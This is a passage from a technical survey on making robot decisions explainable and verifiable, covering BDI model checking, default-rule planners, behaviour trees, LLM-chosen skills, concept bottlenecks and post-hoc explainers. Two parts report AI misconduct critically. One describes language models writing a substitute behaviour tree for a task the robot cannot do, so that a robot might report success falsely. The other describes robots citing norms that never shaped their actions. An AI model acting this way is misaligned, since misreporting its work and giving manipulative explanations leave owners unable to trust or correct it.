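The inspector's question covers one waypoint, given the rover's beliefs at that moment. She would presumably rather know that the rover will never set off for a waypoint it believes is too near a drum, whatever happens on its patrol. Builders can try to prove this with program model checking, in which software runs a program through all its possible executions and checks each one against a stated property. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is the tool for GWENDOLEN. According to *Model Checking AORTA* (2015), AJPF follows one path to the end, backtracks to a point where something else could have happened, and follows the alternative path too.

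Much of what could happen depends on what the sensors detect, so Dennis and colleagues list every perception the program could receive and have the model checker try all combinations. For the rover, the list might contain an obstacle on the way to B, an obstacle on the way to C, and a drum near X. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations at every step. The builders need no model of the waste store, because they are checking what the agent would choose whatever its sensors detect.

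Such a check would find a fault in the two plans above. GWENDOLEN tests a plan's condition when it selects the plan, and it takes in new perceptions after each step. Suppose no drum is near Waypoint X, so the rover selects the first plan for X and records its heading. Then a worker moves a drum next to X and updates the map. The rover now believes that X is too near a drum, but it doesn't test the condition again, so it still sets off for X. A programmer could easily overlook this sequence. She could fix the fault by swapping the two steps, because GWENDOLEN carries out a plan's first step in the same cycle in which it tests the condition.

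AJPF checks the program that the robot will run, not a simplified model of it. It does this in advance, so it doesn't slow the robot down. But the number of cases grows quickly. Twenty perceptions that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations at every step. AJPF saves work by recognising states it has already explored, but Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the search remains large and that checking real programs is typically much slower than checking models.

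They also make clear what the proof is about. One might like to prove that nothing bad ever happens, which in temporal logic is

□ ¬bad

where □ means "at every moment". Dennis and colleagues replace this with

□ B ¬bad

so that the property concerns only what the agent believes. The first formula would require a model of the whole world, while the second requires only the agent's program and a list of its possible perceptions. The resulting guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects".

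The builders of a home robot might prove that it never chooses to carry hot coffee while it believes a child is in the hallway. If the detector misses the child, the robot will carry the coffee into the hallway, and the proof will still be correct. Dennis and colleagues would reply that they want to know whether the agent decides as a human operator would, given the same information. We would not say that a pilot had broken a rule about other aircraft if her instruments showed none. But a parent will care about whether the child is safe, and to show that, the builders also need evidence that the detector is reliable.

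Other researchers have applied the same tools to vehicles, as in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017). *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) translates the agent's program into the language of PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities. It also proposes that the agent run such checks during operation to examine the consequences of its choices. This approach could account for an unreliable detector if someone knows how often the detector fails where the robot works.

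### Citing the rule that decided

The rover appeals to a norm when it says it is not supposed to collide with things. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) argues that a robot may make such an appeal only if the norm helped determine what it did. The paper gives the example of a robot that hurts someone and says it was just trying to help. If nothing in the robot's program represents helping, the norm it cites has no necessary connection to how it chose its action. The paper calls such explanations "crass and manipulative". It calls for explanations that are accurate about causes, the robot's purpose and the norms it followed.

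Arnold and colleagues mention a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that waited for a crossing light at the ramp between pavement and road, trapping a student in a wheelchair who needed the ramp. The company promised to change the robot's map, but the researchers trace the problem to the robot having no concept of blocking other people. If the robot had apologized for getting in the way, it would have been citing a norm it didn't have.

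To show the alternative, they put a simulated robot in a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. It has money for only one of them and two rules to follow:

∀x. F(holding(x) ∧ leftStore)

∀x. G¬(holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x) ∧ leftStore)

F means "at some point" and G means "always". The first rule requires the robot to leave the shop with every item, and the second forbids it to leave with anything it has not bought. The second rule has higher priority, so the robot would never shoplift, however many items it could collect that way. It picks up the glasses, pays for them and leaves.

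Someone then asks why the robot did not leave with everything. The program first checks that the robot did leave something behind, then whether it could have left with both items. It could have, so the program finds the best way to do so, which is to buy the watch and take the glasses without paying. The program compares the rules broken in each case, and the robot replies that it could have left with everything but would have broken more important rules. If the person asks which rules, the robot says that it would have left without paying for the glasses.

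This is a good answer because the robot chose its original actions by the same comparison of rules. But the program works out the alternative only when somebody asks, so the answer isn't quite a report of what went on in the robot at the time. Arnold and colleagues claim only that the procedure approximates the robot's reasoning well. If the person asks why the robot bought the glasses and not the watch, the true answer is that it had no reason, because both choices break the rules equally and the planner breaks ties arbitrarily.

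The person can also change the rules in conversation. If she tells the robot to suppose it didn't have to take everything, it works out that it would have left the shop without breaking any rules. She can then make the change permanent. This is useful only if the robot's explanation names the rule that decided its action, because changing a different rule would not change what it does.

These conversations run in DIARC, a robot architecture developed in Scheutz's group. DIARC can also explain failed actions, using two kinds of readable record. An action script lists the steps of an action and the conditions they need, and the belief state contains what the robot takes to be true. Suppose the script for fetching coffee includes grasping a mug, which requires a mug within reach and an empty gripper. If the robot has no belief that a mug is within reach, it can report that it did not grasp one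 because it found none. If it believed that both conditions held but still failed to grasp the mug, it can report that the grasp itself failed. Arnold and colleagues argue that without an explicit plan there is no way to distinguish a fumble from an action based on a false belief. A robot might drop a mug because its grip slipped or because it wrongly believed that someone had told it to let go, and its owner would want to address each problem differently.

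Nirenburg and McShane's language-endowed intelligent agents translate both people's requests and what their cameras detect into the formal language they reason in. In the demonstration with the lost keys, the ground robot's plan for finding an object required it to know what the object was, what it looked like and where its owner last saw it. The request only identified the object, so the robot asked for the other two facts, and its log records which missing fact prompted each question. The program also words its reports to suit the listener. "North of the couch" is a good description for another robot, but most people would rather hear that the keys are "behind the couch."

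### Who writes the plans, and who checks the beliefs

People have to write the plans. In the design of Luckcuck and colleagues, they do so in advance, for a particular mission and environment. That is reasonable for a waste store, where the drums and waypoints are known and a mistake could be serious. A kitchen is less predictable. If nobody has written a plan for brewing a fresh pot of coffee, the robot can explain that it has no such plan, but it can't make the coffee.

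Luckcuck and colleagues reply in a footnote that their approach should also work for robots that learn new plans, as long as the agent and the explainer can both read them. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) lists BDI agents that use generated plans, and a hybrid of a BDI agent and a large language model, but only as prototypes. The earlier guarantees were proved only for the program that the builders checked, so they would have to run the model checker again each time the robot added a plan. A generated plan may also be readable without recording why its steps are a good idea.

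Even hand-written plans can be hard to follow when there are many of them. Koeman and colleagues report general agreement that BDI programs are hard to debug, because events combine in unexpected ways and the agent may handle several at once. Someone who can read every plan may therefore still fail to predict what the robot will do. Storing events, as Koeman and colleagues do, helps that person find out afterwards what happened.

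The more serious difficulty is that explicit reasoning starts from beliefs, most of which come from perception. Dennis and colleagues give the code for a simulated rescue robot that searches a grid of squares for buried people. If the robot leaves a square without believing that a person is there, it records the square as empty. Once it has recorded every square as empty, it concludes that the whole area is empty. Each step is readable, but the conclusion is false if a sensor misses even one person. The home robot that missed the black mug made the same mistake.

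People can also read the process that produces some beliefs. Dennis and colleagues put an abstraction engine between the sensors and the agent to turn measurements into statements. For example, it might turn precise coordinates into the belief that a vehicle is close enough to its intended position, and an engineer can look up what counts as close enough. The same would work for the rover's distance from a drum, but not for recognising a mug with a neural network.

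Arnold and colleagues assume that their simulated robot can observe the whole shop, that it knows exactly how the shop works, and that every action has its expected effect. They call dropping these assumptions "pivotal" to using the method on a physical robot, but they leave open how a robot should explain a decision based on probabilities or an incomplete view.

As a partial remedy, Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that the rover could show its operator an image of what it perceived as an obstacle, so that she can judge whether there was one. This is easy when the robot has perceived something, because there is a belief to attach the image to, but a missed mug leaves no such belief. However, their explainer also stores raw sensor data, so the home robot could show its owner the picture of the counter from which it concluded that there was no coffee. She would see the mug and know that the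 detector had missed it, though not why.

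## Learned parts joined through readable interfaces

If a robot concludes that there is no mug on the counter, but its owner sees one in the robot's picture, she will want to correct the mistake as well as understand it. She can do so only if the robot stores the statement "no mug on the counter" in a form she can change, and if its next decision depends on that statement. Some researchers want every interface between a robot's modules to use statements like this, which people can read and correct. With such interfaces in place, they accept learning in any module, including the one that chooses the robot's actions.

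The case for joining learned parts starts from the limits of hand-written reasoning, which gets most of its facts from learned perception anyway and can't include a plan for every request. After a failure, an owner or engineer mostly needs to find the faulty module and fix it without retraining the robot. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConceptTree* that when a robot selects the wrong skill, it is hard to tell whether it misperceived the scene or decided badly. A readable interface, such as the list of objects that a detector sends to a planner, makes it possible to tell these errors apart.

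### Default rules and their exceptions

Mohan Sridharan, a roboticist at the University of Edinburgh, has worked for more than a decade on architectures that combine logic, probability and learning. In *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models*, he argues that deep networks should be one tool among many in a robot, because they may decide arbitrarily in truly new situations and because engineers who trace a decision to particular nodes or layers often cannot say what those nodes mean. His robots still plan mostly by logic, an approach close to that of BDI agents, but they learn some of their rules and use learned models to recognise objects.

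The main architecture is the subject of Sridharan, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *REBA*. It reasons about rooms and objects in logic, and about small grid cells within those rooms in probabilities. A robot that doesn't know where a cup is can still plan, because its designers give it default rules, which hold unless there is evidence against them. The paper's main example is textbooks, which are typically in the main library and otherwise in an auxiliary one. Adapted to the coffee errand, two such rules would look like this:

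```
initial default d1(X) : loc(X) = kitchen       if cup(X)
initial default d2(X) : loc(X) = dining_room   if cup(X)
prefer(d1(X), d2(X))
```

X can be any cup, loc is its location at the start, and the last line gives the kitchen rule priority. The robot concludes that cup1 is in the kitchen and plans to go there, grasp it and bring it back. Suppose it searches the kitchen without finding the cup. The program then adds an observation to its history, with the time step at the end:

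```
obs(rob1, loc(cup1) ≠ kitchen, 2)
```

The robot has no record of anything moving the cup since the start. If the cup had been in the kitchen then, it would still be there, so the observation contradicts the default. The program resolves the contradiction by treating cup1 as an exception to d1. Now d2 applies, and the robot plans a trip to the dining room. It still expects other cups to be in the kitchen. Logicians call this non-monotonic reasoning, because a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion.

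A builder could instead give the kitchen rule a probability, such as 0.9. Sridharan and colleagues tried this in simulation with a planner that used only probabilities. A higher value helped when objects were always in their usual places, but when objects were never there, the robot took more actions and succeeded less often as the value rose. A default rule doesn't require the builder to choose the right probability, and the robot can set the rule aside after one contrary observation.

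To carry out a step of the plan, the program picks out the cells and objects that matter for that step and chooses movements by their probable results. It then converts uncertain sensor readings into plain statements and passes them back to the logic as observations. A person can correct this interface by adding an observation, a default or an exception. In one trial, a robot without an arm went to fetch a bag of crisps, and a helper in the kitchen placed a bag on it. When the robot returned, the person who had asked for crisps told it that the bag contained chocolates. The program inferred that the helper had handed over the wrong bag, and the robot went back for the right one.

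Trials on physical robots also favoured the combination. In 15 paired trials in an office building, a planner that used only probabilities took 1.64 times as long as REBA on average. In 15 more, with a robot acting as a butler, it took 2.3 times as long. People handed over the objects in these trials, so they tested finding objects rather than grasping them.

### A behaviour tree for the coffee errand

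Many robots use a behaviour tree to decide which skill to run next. The leaves of the tree are conditions to check and actions to perform. The program goes through the tree several times a second, and each node returns success, failure or "running". A sequence node runs its children in order and fails as soon as one of them fails. A fallback node tries its children in order and succeeds as soon as one of them succeeds. A tree for the coffee errand might look like this:

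```
Fallback: run the errand
    Sequence: bring coffee
        Fallback: get a full mug
            Condition: holding a full mug?
            Sequence: try the kitchen
                navigate(kitchen)
                detect(full mug)
                pick(full mug)
            Sequence: try the dining room
                navigate(dining room)
                detect(full mug)
                pick(full mug)
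        navigate(living room)
        hand_over(full mug)
    navigate(living room)
```

The robot isn't holding a mug, so it goes to the kitchen. The detector finds nothing there, so the kitchen sequence fails before the robot tries to pick anything up. The same happens in the dining room. The fallback "get a full mug" now has no options left, so it fails, and "bring coffee" fails too. The robot then carries out the last line, which sends it back with an empty gripper.

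The tree takes the result each skill returns and selects the next skill to run. Learned networks can handle detection and grasping without any change to the tree. An engineer who has logged the results can see that detection failed in both rooms, and the owner can have someone add a branch for the study.

A reader who overlooks a small setting in such a tree can misjudge what the robot will do. For example, if "get a full mug" starts again from its first child on every pass, the robot will set off for the dining room and immediately turn back to try the kitchen again. Software for behaviour trees therefore lets builders make a node resume where it left off. But then the robot no longer rechecks whether it is holding a full mug, so it will keep searching even after somebody has put one in its gripper.

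### Language models that choose from a list of skills

A language model can decide which skills to use, so that nobody has to write a plan for each request. An early and influential system was SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues at Google described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). The robot has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description. A language model scores how useful each skill would be as the next step. A separately trained network looks at the camera image and estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from where the robot is. SayCan multiplies the two scores and runs the skill with the highest product. For a robot in the living room that has been asked for coffee, the scores might be these:

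| Skill | Usefulness | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mug | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Go to the kitchen | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the sofa | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

Picking up the mug is the most useful step, but there is no mug within reach, so the robot goes to the kitchen. It then scores the skills again with that step added to the text. The table is a fair explanation of the choice because the robot used those numbers to choose. But the numbers come from networks, and a low score doesn't show its cause. If the robot reaches the counter and the feasibility of picking up the mug is still 0.05, the mug may be missing, out of reach or undetected by the network. People can correct such a robot most directly by changing its list of skills.

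Later designs give the language model a narrower job or check its output. In one that Sridharan describes, the model uses a household's recent tasks to predict which are likely to come next, and a conventional planner works out the actions. If coffee usually comes before breakfast, the robot could prepare for both on one trip to the kitchen. An owner who isn't having breakfast could remove that task from the predicted list before the robot acts on it. Sridharan reports that this combination was substantially more accurate and efficient than language models or hand-built knowledge alone.

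In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agents* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026), a language model writes a whole behaviour tree before the robot moves. The model first retrieves a "contract" from the robot. This contract lists the skills, their parameters and the permitted kinds of node, and can include templates for common patterns such as searching several places in turn. The model then writes a tree for the request and submits it to the robot's software, which rejects any tree that uses an unknown skill, a wrong parameter or a forbidden node, and returns the errors so that the model can try again. A person can therefore intervene in either the contract or the finished tree.

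They tested this with a large commercial model, Sonnet 4.6, and a smaller open one, Gemma4:31b, on 110 simulated tasks. With the templates, the robot completed 106 tasks when Sonnet wrote the trees and 91 when Gemma did. Without them, the totals fell to 101 for Sonnet and 55 for Gemma. Gemma had the most trouble with searches that need a fallback node, such as looking for bread in the pantry and then the fridge, and putting it on the table. It never succeeded at these tasks without a template and succeeded 58 percent of the time with one. Both models also produced working trees for most of 14 tasks on a physical wheeled robot, although one tree made the robot spin continuously when the request was to pan back and forth.

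A valid tree can still be wrong for the request. Salfity and colleagues also made ten requests that the robots had no skills for, so the models should have written no tree. The models declined between five and seven of the ten, depending on the model and the robot. In most of the other cases, they wrote a valid tree for a similar task that the robot could do. For example, a model asked to call the elevator might have the robot drive there and wait. A home robot with no skill for brewing coffee might drive to the coffee machine, wait, and report success.

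Anyone who read that tree beforehand would see that it has no step for making coffee. Salfity and colleagues suggest that the model could summarise the tree in plain language or that an operator could inspect it, but have not yet demonstrated either. Because the tree governs what the robot does next, an explanation drawn from it can be faithful about the errand, but it cannot show how or why the model chose that tree in response to the request.

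### Networks that must name what they see

A concept bottleneck puts a readable interface inside the learned part. The network first predicts a fixed set of named properties, called concepts, and only those predictions go to the part that decides. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole system as h(g(x)), where detectors g turn an image x into concept values and a second model h turns those values into a decision. The same design can work with a language model, which answers fixed questions, such as whether there is a child in the hallway, and a written rule then maps the answers to an action.

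ConceptTree applies the idea to robot arms. A fixed network turns the camera image into features, and a learned layer turns the features into a raw score z for each concept. The program rescales every score to a value between 0 and 1:

c = σ(pz + q)

Here p and q are numbers learned for that concept, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A decision tree then compares one concept at a time with a learned threshold until it reaches a skill. On the coffee errand, "gripper holds a mug" might be 0.04 and "mug on the counter" 0.08, both below their thresholds, so the tree selects "return to the living room". Without retraining anything, the owner can set "mug on the counter" to 1 and run the tree again, and it then selects "pick up the mug".

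Wen and colleagues tested ConceptTree on four tasks with a real robot, the hardest of which was brewing coffee by hand. They report that it had the best overall completion rates of the methods they compared, including a vision-language model that chose skills directly from the image, with the clearest gains on the more complex tasks. They also show cases in which changing one concept corrected a wrong choice. However, this corrects only that one decision, because the detector is unchanged and will repeat the same error, such as missing a black mug.

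Concepts also need labelled examples, and with 30 concepts someone has to label each image 30 times. Wen and colleagues avoid this by having a language model propose the concepts and a vision-language model label the training images. The robot needs neither model when it runs. But if the labelling model consistently misses black mugs on black counters, the robot will learn to miss them too.

A network that outputs concepts does not necessarily have a bottleneck. The manipulation policy in *HiMaCon* (2025) feeds one internal representation into two branches, one that predicts concepts and one that produces actions. Training on the concepts can improve the shared representation, but changing a predicted concept would not change what the arm does, because the action branch never receives it. A concept can also strongly affect decisions without being readable. In *Prism* (2026), a program that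 plays the board game Go chooses its moves through concepts, one of which the paper labels C16. When the experimenters replaced the moves that C16 led to with random ones, the program's win rate fell from 100 percent to 51.8 percent. A person who wanted to correct C16 would still first need to know what it stands for.

### Information that leaks through a name

Even in a true bottleneck, a concept can carry information that its name doesn't cover, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classified a person as male partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

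Suppose the robot's training examples include many errands on which it turned back because a child was in the hallway, but its list of concepts doesn't include children. The network might learn to give "mug on the counter" a value of 0.95 when the hallway is empty and 0.70 when a child is there. The decision tree can then separate the two cases with a threshold of 0.80. Someone reading the values would see that there is probably a mug in both cases, but not why the robot fetched it on one errand and turned back on the other. If she raises the value to 1 because she can see the mug, she also removes the only information the tree had about the child.

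*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. If C is the true concept, Ĉ the value that the network computes for it and Y the correct decision, there is leakage when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

In the example, the computed value for the mug predicts the right action better than the mug's actual presence does. Such leakage can make a robot more successful, so engineers will not find it by looking for failures. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* proposes a test that starts with the concepts that should matter least to the decision and adds the others one by one. At each stage, it compares how well the network's values and the true values predict the answer. If the computed value of "toaster on the left" predicts when the robot turns back,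 and the toaster's real position doesn't, the computed value contains other information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) offers another measure, validated mainly on artificial data.

ConceptTree's training seems to allow leakage. It penalises concept values that disagree with the labels, and also values from which a simple classifier cannot predict the right skill. The second penalty should help the robot choose skills well, but it also encourages concept values to carry any information that improves the choice, even if the concept's name doesn't cover it.

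One remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before the decision. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised way of limiting the information that gets through. Rounding turns both 0.70 and 0.95 into "yes", which removes the difference that indicated a child. The robot then needs a separate concept for children, or it will carry hot coffee past one. Other designs let more information through by giving the decision part an extra, unnamed channel from the image. *In Defense of Information Leakage* notes that closing such a channel can make the decisions substantially worse. Builders who keep it open cannot claim that the named concepts explain the decision.

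### Five facts at 95 percent

All four interfaces depend on perception. Suppose the robot will bring coffee only if five things are true: the kitchen door is open, there is a mug on the counter, the mug is full, the gripper is empty and no child is in the hallway. Suppose also that it gets each of these right 95 percent of the time, and that its errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is

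0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so on about 23 errands in 100 the robot acts on at least one false belief. When its owner asks why it came back, it may reply that there was no mug on the counter. That is a truthful report of its belief, but the mug is there.

The problem grows with the number of facts. Skirzyński and colleagues use Sudoku boards as a test case. A program has to check 27 rows, columns and blocks, and one mistaken check is enough to make it reject a valid board. At 95 percent accuracy per check, it would reject about three valid boards in four. Adding concepts to make a robot's reasoning more complete therefore also creates more ways for it to be wrong.

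Errors in a real kitchen are seldom independent, since poor light can hide both the mug and the child. If the robot relies on five facts, each 95 percent likely to be right, the chance that all five are right can be anywhere from 75 to 95 percent, depending on how the errors overlap. More overlap means fewer bad errands, but several beliefs are then wrong together, and a person who checks one against another may find that they agree. Some errors also do more harm than others. The coffee is late if the robot wrongly believes that a child is in the hallway, but the robot may scald somebody if it wrongly believes that the hallway is empty.

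### Passing on doubt and learning from failure

A robot can attach a degree of certainty to each fact. *Cognitive Adequacy* (Sridharan, 2022) gives the example of a robot that is 90 percent certain it saw a book in the office. REBA uses such probabilities when it searches a room, but drops them at the interface with its logical part, which treats any statement that is more than about 90 percent probable as certain. If five statements are each just over 90 percent probable and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 59 percent.

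Suppose a mug is as likely to be on the counter as not, and the detector is right 95 percent of the time in either case. If the robot looks once and finds no mug, it can be 95 percent sure that there is none, which is enough for REBA to record the mug's absence as a fact. A second look that also finds none would raise this to 99.7 percent if the detector's errors were independent. But if the detector missed a black mug on a black counter, it will probably miss it again, so the second look adds very little and the robot's stated confidence would be too high.

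REBA can at least withdraw a mistaken fact when later evidence contradicts it, as it did with the chocolates. But its explanation may be mistaken too. The robot waiter in *Mixed Logical and Probabilistic Reasoning for Planning and Explanation Generation in Robotics* (2015) explains surprises by assuming that something happened that it did not cause. A home robot that reasoned this way and remembered seeing the black mug an hour earlier might tell its owner that somebody had taken it.

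If the decision maker receives a confidence score with each fact, the robot can ask about the facts it is unsure of. Skirzyński and colleagues' Sudoku program abstains when it is unsure and asks a person to verify the few concepts that would help most, such as one row and one block. In their illustration, this raises the share of cases the program can settle at a required accuracy from 20 to 40 percent. A home robot could similarly send its owner a picture of the counter and ask whether there is a mug, which would take less of her time than a wasted errand. However, rounding concepts to yes or no to prevent leakage discards the score that would show when the robot is unsure. The robot could instead base its decision on the rounded value and use the score only to choose when to ask.

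Robots can also learn readable rules from their failures. In *Cognitive Adequacy*, a robot tries to pick up a cup in the kitchen and fails. It knows that the cup is heavy and its arm is light, and from this it learns a new rule:

```
impossible pickup(rob1, C) if arm(rob1, light), obj_weight(C, heavy)
```

The next time, the robot can leave the heavy cup alone and give the rule as its reason. It answers questions by tracing its beliefs and rules. When asked why it did not pick up a red cube first, it replies that the cube was below a green mug.

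*Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (2020) uses a similar method to judge scenes, for example whether a stack of objects will fall over. The robot first tries to reason from its existing knowledge, and the program trains a deep network only if that isn't enough. The program also uses decision trees to extract new rules for later reasoning. Sridharan reports that such robots did better than ones based only on deep networks and needed far less data and computing.

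A learned rule may still be wrong. If the cup slipped because it was wet, the robot will avoid heavy cups for no good reason, but its owner can read the rule and delete it. Overlooking a mug is harder to learn from because the robot doesn't register a failure. It never tries to grasp the mug, and its search ends with a plausible observation that the kitchen contains none. The robot can learn from that mistake only if somebody tells it the mug was there.

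## Explainers attached to an existing robot

A company that already sells a home robot could attach programs that answer questions from the robot's logs and messages, rather than rebuild the robot around default rules or named concepts. These programs only read what the robot's modules already publish, so the robot plans, drives and grasps as well as before, as long as it has computing power to spare.

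The case for attached explainers is strongest when something fails outside the decision maker. A BDI agent can cite the plan that sent the robot to the kitchen, but that plan doesn't explain why the robot never got there if its charger was left plugged in. The user may not know which module to ask about. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) points out that people tend to ask why the robot did not go to the kitchen, not why its pose estimation failed. Attached explainers can cover any module that leaves a record, and builders can choose a different explanation method for each.

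### One language model for the whole robot

The simplest design gives the robot's records to a single language model. In *Explaining Autonomy*, Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024) had a model retrieve relevant passages from a robot's logs and write explanations from them. They tested the system on a navigation test from a European robotics competition and surveyed technical users about the explanations.

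Other systems condense the data first. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) summarizes a failed task at three levels. At the lowest level, the program turns camera images into lists of objects and their spatial relations, and labels any sounds. The middle level keeps only the moments when something changed, and the top level keeps only the scene at the end of each subgoal. A language model then checks in order whether each subgoal succeeded. In one example, a simulated robot has to boil water. At 44 seconds it should be putting a pot on the stove, but its gripper is empty. Because the subgoal failed, the program gives the model the earlier events, which include the sound of something dropping at 36 seconds, and the model infers that the robot dropped the pot on the way. If every subgoal had succeeded but the water was still cold, the model would have compared the plan with the final scene.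 It might have found that the robot put the pot on one burner and lit another.

In simulation, where REFLECT had perfect object detection, human judges rated 88 percent of its explanations of execution failures correct and informative. With recordings from a real robot arm, this fell to 69 percent, or 50 percent without sound. In these recordings, a person controlled the arm remotely to imitate a robot's mistakes. REFLECT's explanations could therefore be right about what happened to a pot or an egg, but they could not be faithful to the robot's decisions, because the robot made none.

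In *I Can Tell What I am Doing*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) present RONAR, which narrates what a robot is doing based on its camera images, joint positions and progress through its plan. They recorded 70 runs of household tasks by a one-armed mobile robot. RONAR explained failures about 19 percent better with all three kinds of data than with images alone. In a study with 24 people, its narration also helped participants find and explain failures, whereas showing them all the raw sensor data helped no more than showing them a video. But RONAR loses some failures when it condenses the data. Even when it kept about 250 moments per run, they included only 74 percent of the failures.

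Both programs run their own object detector on the robot's images. RONAR uses YOLO-World, which is also one of the robot's detectors. If the robot misses a black mug on a black counter, RONAR will probably miss it too, and its narration will seem to confirm that the counter was empty. An explainer with a better detector might tell the woman that there was a mug on the counter, which would be useful, but it would not tell her that the robot believed there was none.

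### Reading the robot's own beliefs

*Grounding Embodied Question-Answering with State Summaries from Existing Robot Modules* addresses this problem with RACCOON, which gets its information from the robot's modules. Bustamante, Knauer and colleagues built it at the German Aerospace Center for EDAN, a wheelchair with a robot arm. For example, a user asks whether EDAN can locate the microwave. The camera image contains a microwave, but EDAN's object locator has missed it, so the correct answer is no. A model that answers from the image would answer yes. RACCOON gives a language model the list of objects that EDAN has located, and the model answers that EDAN can't locate the microwave.

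RACCOON first identifies which modules a question concerns. The researchers collected 322 example questions and labelled each with the module that could answer it. RACCOON turns every question into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for questions with similar meanings. A classifier uses these numbers to choose a module for a new question, and RACCOON may add the modules assigned to the two most similar examples. Each chosen module returns a short text about its current state, and the language model receives only those texts. This selection cut the average time to an answer from 9.35 to 3.99 seconds.

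RACCOON answered 92 percent of 63 questions about two scenes truthfully, compared with 32 percent for a model given only the camera images. One of the researchers judged the answers, counting an answer as truthful if it agreed with the robot's internal state, which the other model did not receive. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a robot's beliefs are hard to infer from camera images than that RACCOON reasons well.

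If the woman had asked the coffee robot while it was at the counter, an explainer like RACCOON could have told her that the robot had not located a mug. If she asked four minutes later in the living room, the answer would have to come from the robot's memory. EDAN's memory summary would not include an overlooked mug, because it lists recent actions and the objects involved in them.

### A different explainer for each module

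RACCOON selects modules but uses one language model for all its explanations, whereas HEXAR gives each module a component explainer with its own method. Love and colleagues tested HEXAR on a TIAGo robot that could drive between rooms, speak, ask people for help and recommend a pizza based on the available ingredients. A task planner turned each request into a sequence of these skills. To bring coffee, for example, the robot might drive to the kitchen, ask someone there to hand it the coffee, and drive back.

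A component explainer is a pair

e = ⟨f, V⟩

where V is the set of events it observes and f(q, C) is a function that turns a question q and a context C into an explanation. A separate program, the selector, chooses the explainer and supplies the context. This consists of the task, the sequence of skills and how each one ended, whether the plan was valid, and when the task took place. The navigation explainer can use those times to ignore logs from other errands.

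To choose an explainer, the selector retrieves the robot's latest plan. If a skill failed, it picks the explainer for that skill, and if the plan was invalid, it picks the explainer for the planner, regardless of the question. Otherwise, a language model chooses based on the wording of the question. Ignoring the question after a failure works well if the user asks "What happened?" But if one plan included a pizza recommendation and a failed trip, a user who asked about the pizza would get an explanation of the trip.

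Love and colleagues deliberately used a variety of methods, to show that HEXAR can combine them:

| Module | Method | What the explainer works from |
|---|---|---|
| Task planner | Language model | The request, the plan, any errors in it and the status of each skill |
| Navigation | Language model | Filtered navigation logs, with examples of what can go wrong |
| Speech | Fixed template | Whether the robot ran out of time while speaking |
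| Asking for help | Causal counterfactuals | A causal model of how the skill runs |
| Pizza recommender | LIME | How the recommendation depends on the ingredients |

### Finding a change that would have made the difference

The explainer for asking for help adapts a method for behaviour trees from *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025). The method answers contrastive questions (why one outcome and not another) by looking for a change that would have led to the other outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a robot running a memory exercise ends the task instead of repeating a sequence of symbols. The explanation is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower.

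To find such changes, the program builds a causal model, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The model has variables for whether each node of the behaviour tree ran, what it returned and, for action nodes, which action was selected. Other variables describe the robot's situation at different times, such as whether the detector has listed a mug. Many of the arrows follow from the tree's structure, such as those linking each step of a sequence to the next.

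Suppose the coffee robot's tree contains the sequence navigate, detect, pick. The robot reached the kitchen, but the detector listed no full mug, so it never tried to pick one up. Someone asks why not. The program changes one variable at a time and works out what would have followed:

| Change | What would have followed | Is it a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation fails | Neither detect nor pick runs | No |
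| The detector lists a full mug | Detect succeeds and pick runs | Yes |
| Detect returns success | Pick runs | Yes |

The robot can then say that it did not try to pick up a mug because the detector listed none, and that it would have tried if the detector had listed one. If no single change is enough, the program tries two at once, then three, up to a set limit. For example, it would need two changes if picking required both a listed mug and an empty gripper, and the robot had neither. It stops at the smallest number of changes that works and returns every explanation of that size. One question about a tree with only five nodes produced eight explanations, so somebody still has to decide which to give the user.

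This is a post-hoc method, but it stays close to the robot's actual decisions because it runs the tree's own nodes on the changed values. This only works if the nodes always return the same result for the same input. Somebody also has to specify which variables each node reads and changes, and a cause that is missing from this model can't appear in an explanation. In the coffee example, the search ends at the detector's list unless somebody has modelled why a detector might miss a black mug.

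### Which ingredient mattered

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs no causal model. It treats a module as a black box and requires only that the explainer can run it on new inputs. LIME makes many altered copies of the original input, records the module's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. For a pizza recommender with k ingredients, the formula could be

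g = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

Each z is 1 if an ingredient is available and 0 if it isn't. Its weight w shows how much that ingredient raises the estimated probability of a particular pizza. HEXAR's explainer uses LIME to find the most relevant ingredient.

Suppose the robot recommends a Hawaiian pizza only when it has both ham and pineapple. The probability is then 1 with both ingredients and 0 with one or neither. If LIME gives these four cases equal weight, the best-fitting formula is

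g = −0.25 + 0.5 × ham + 0.5 × pineapple

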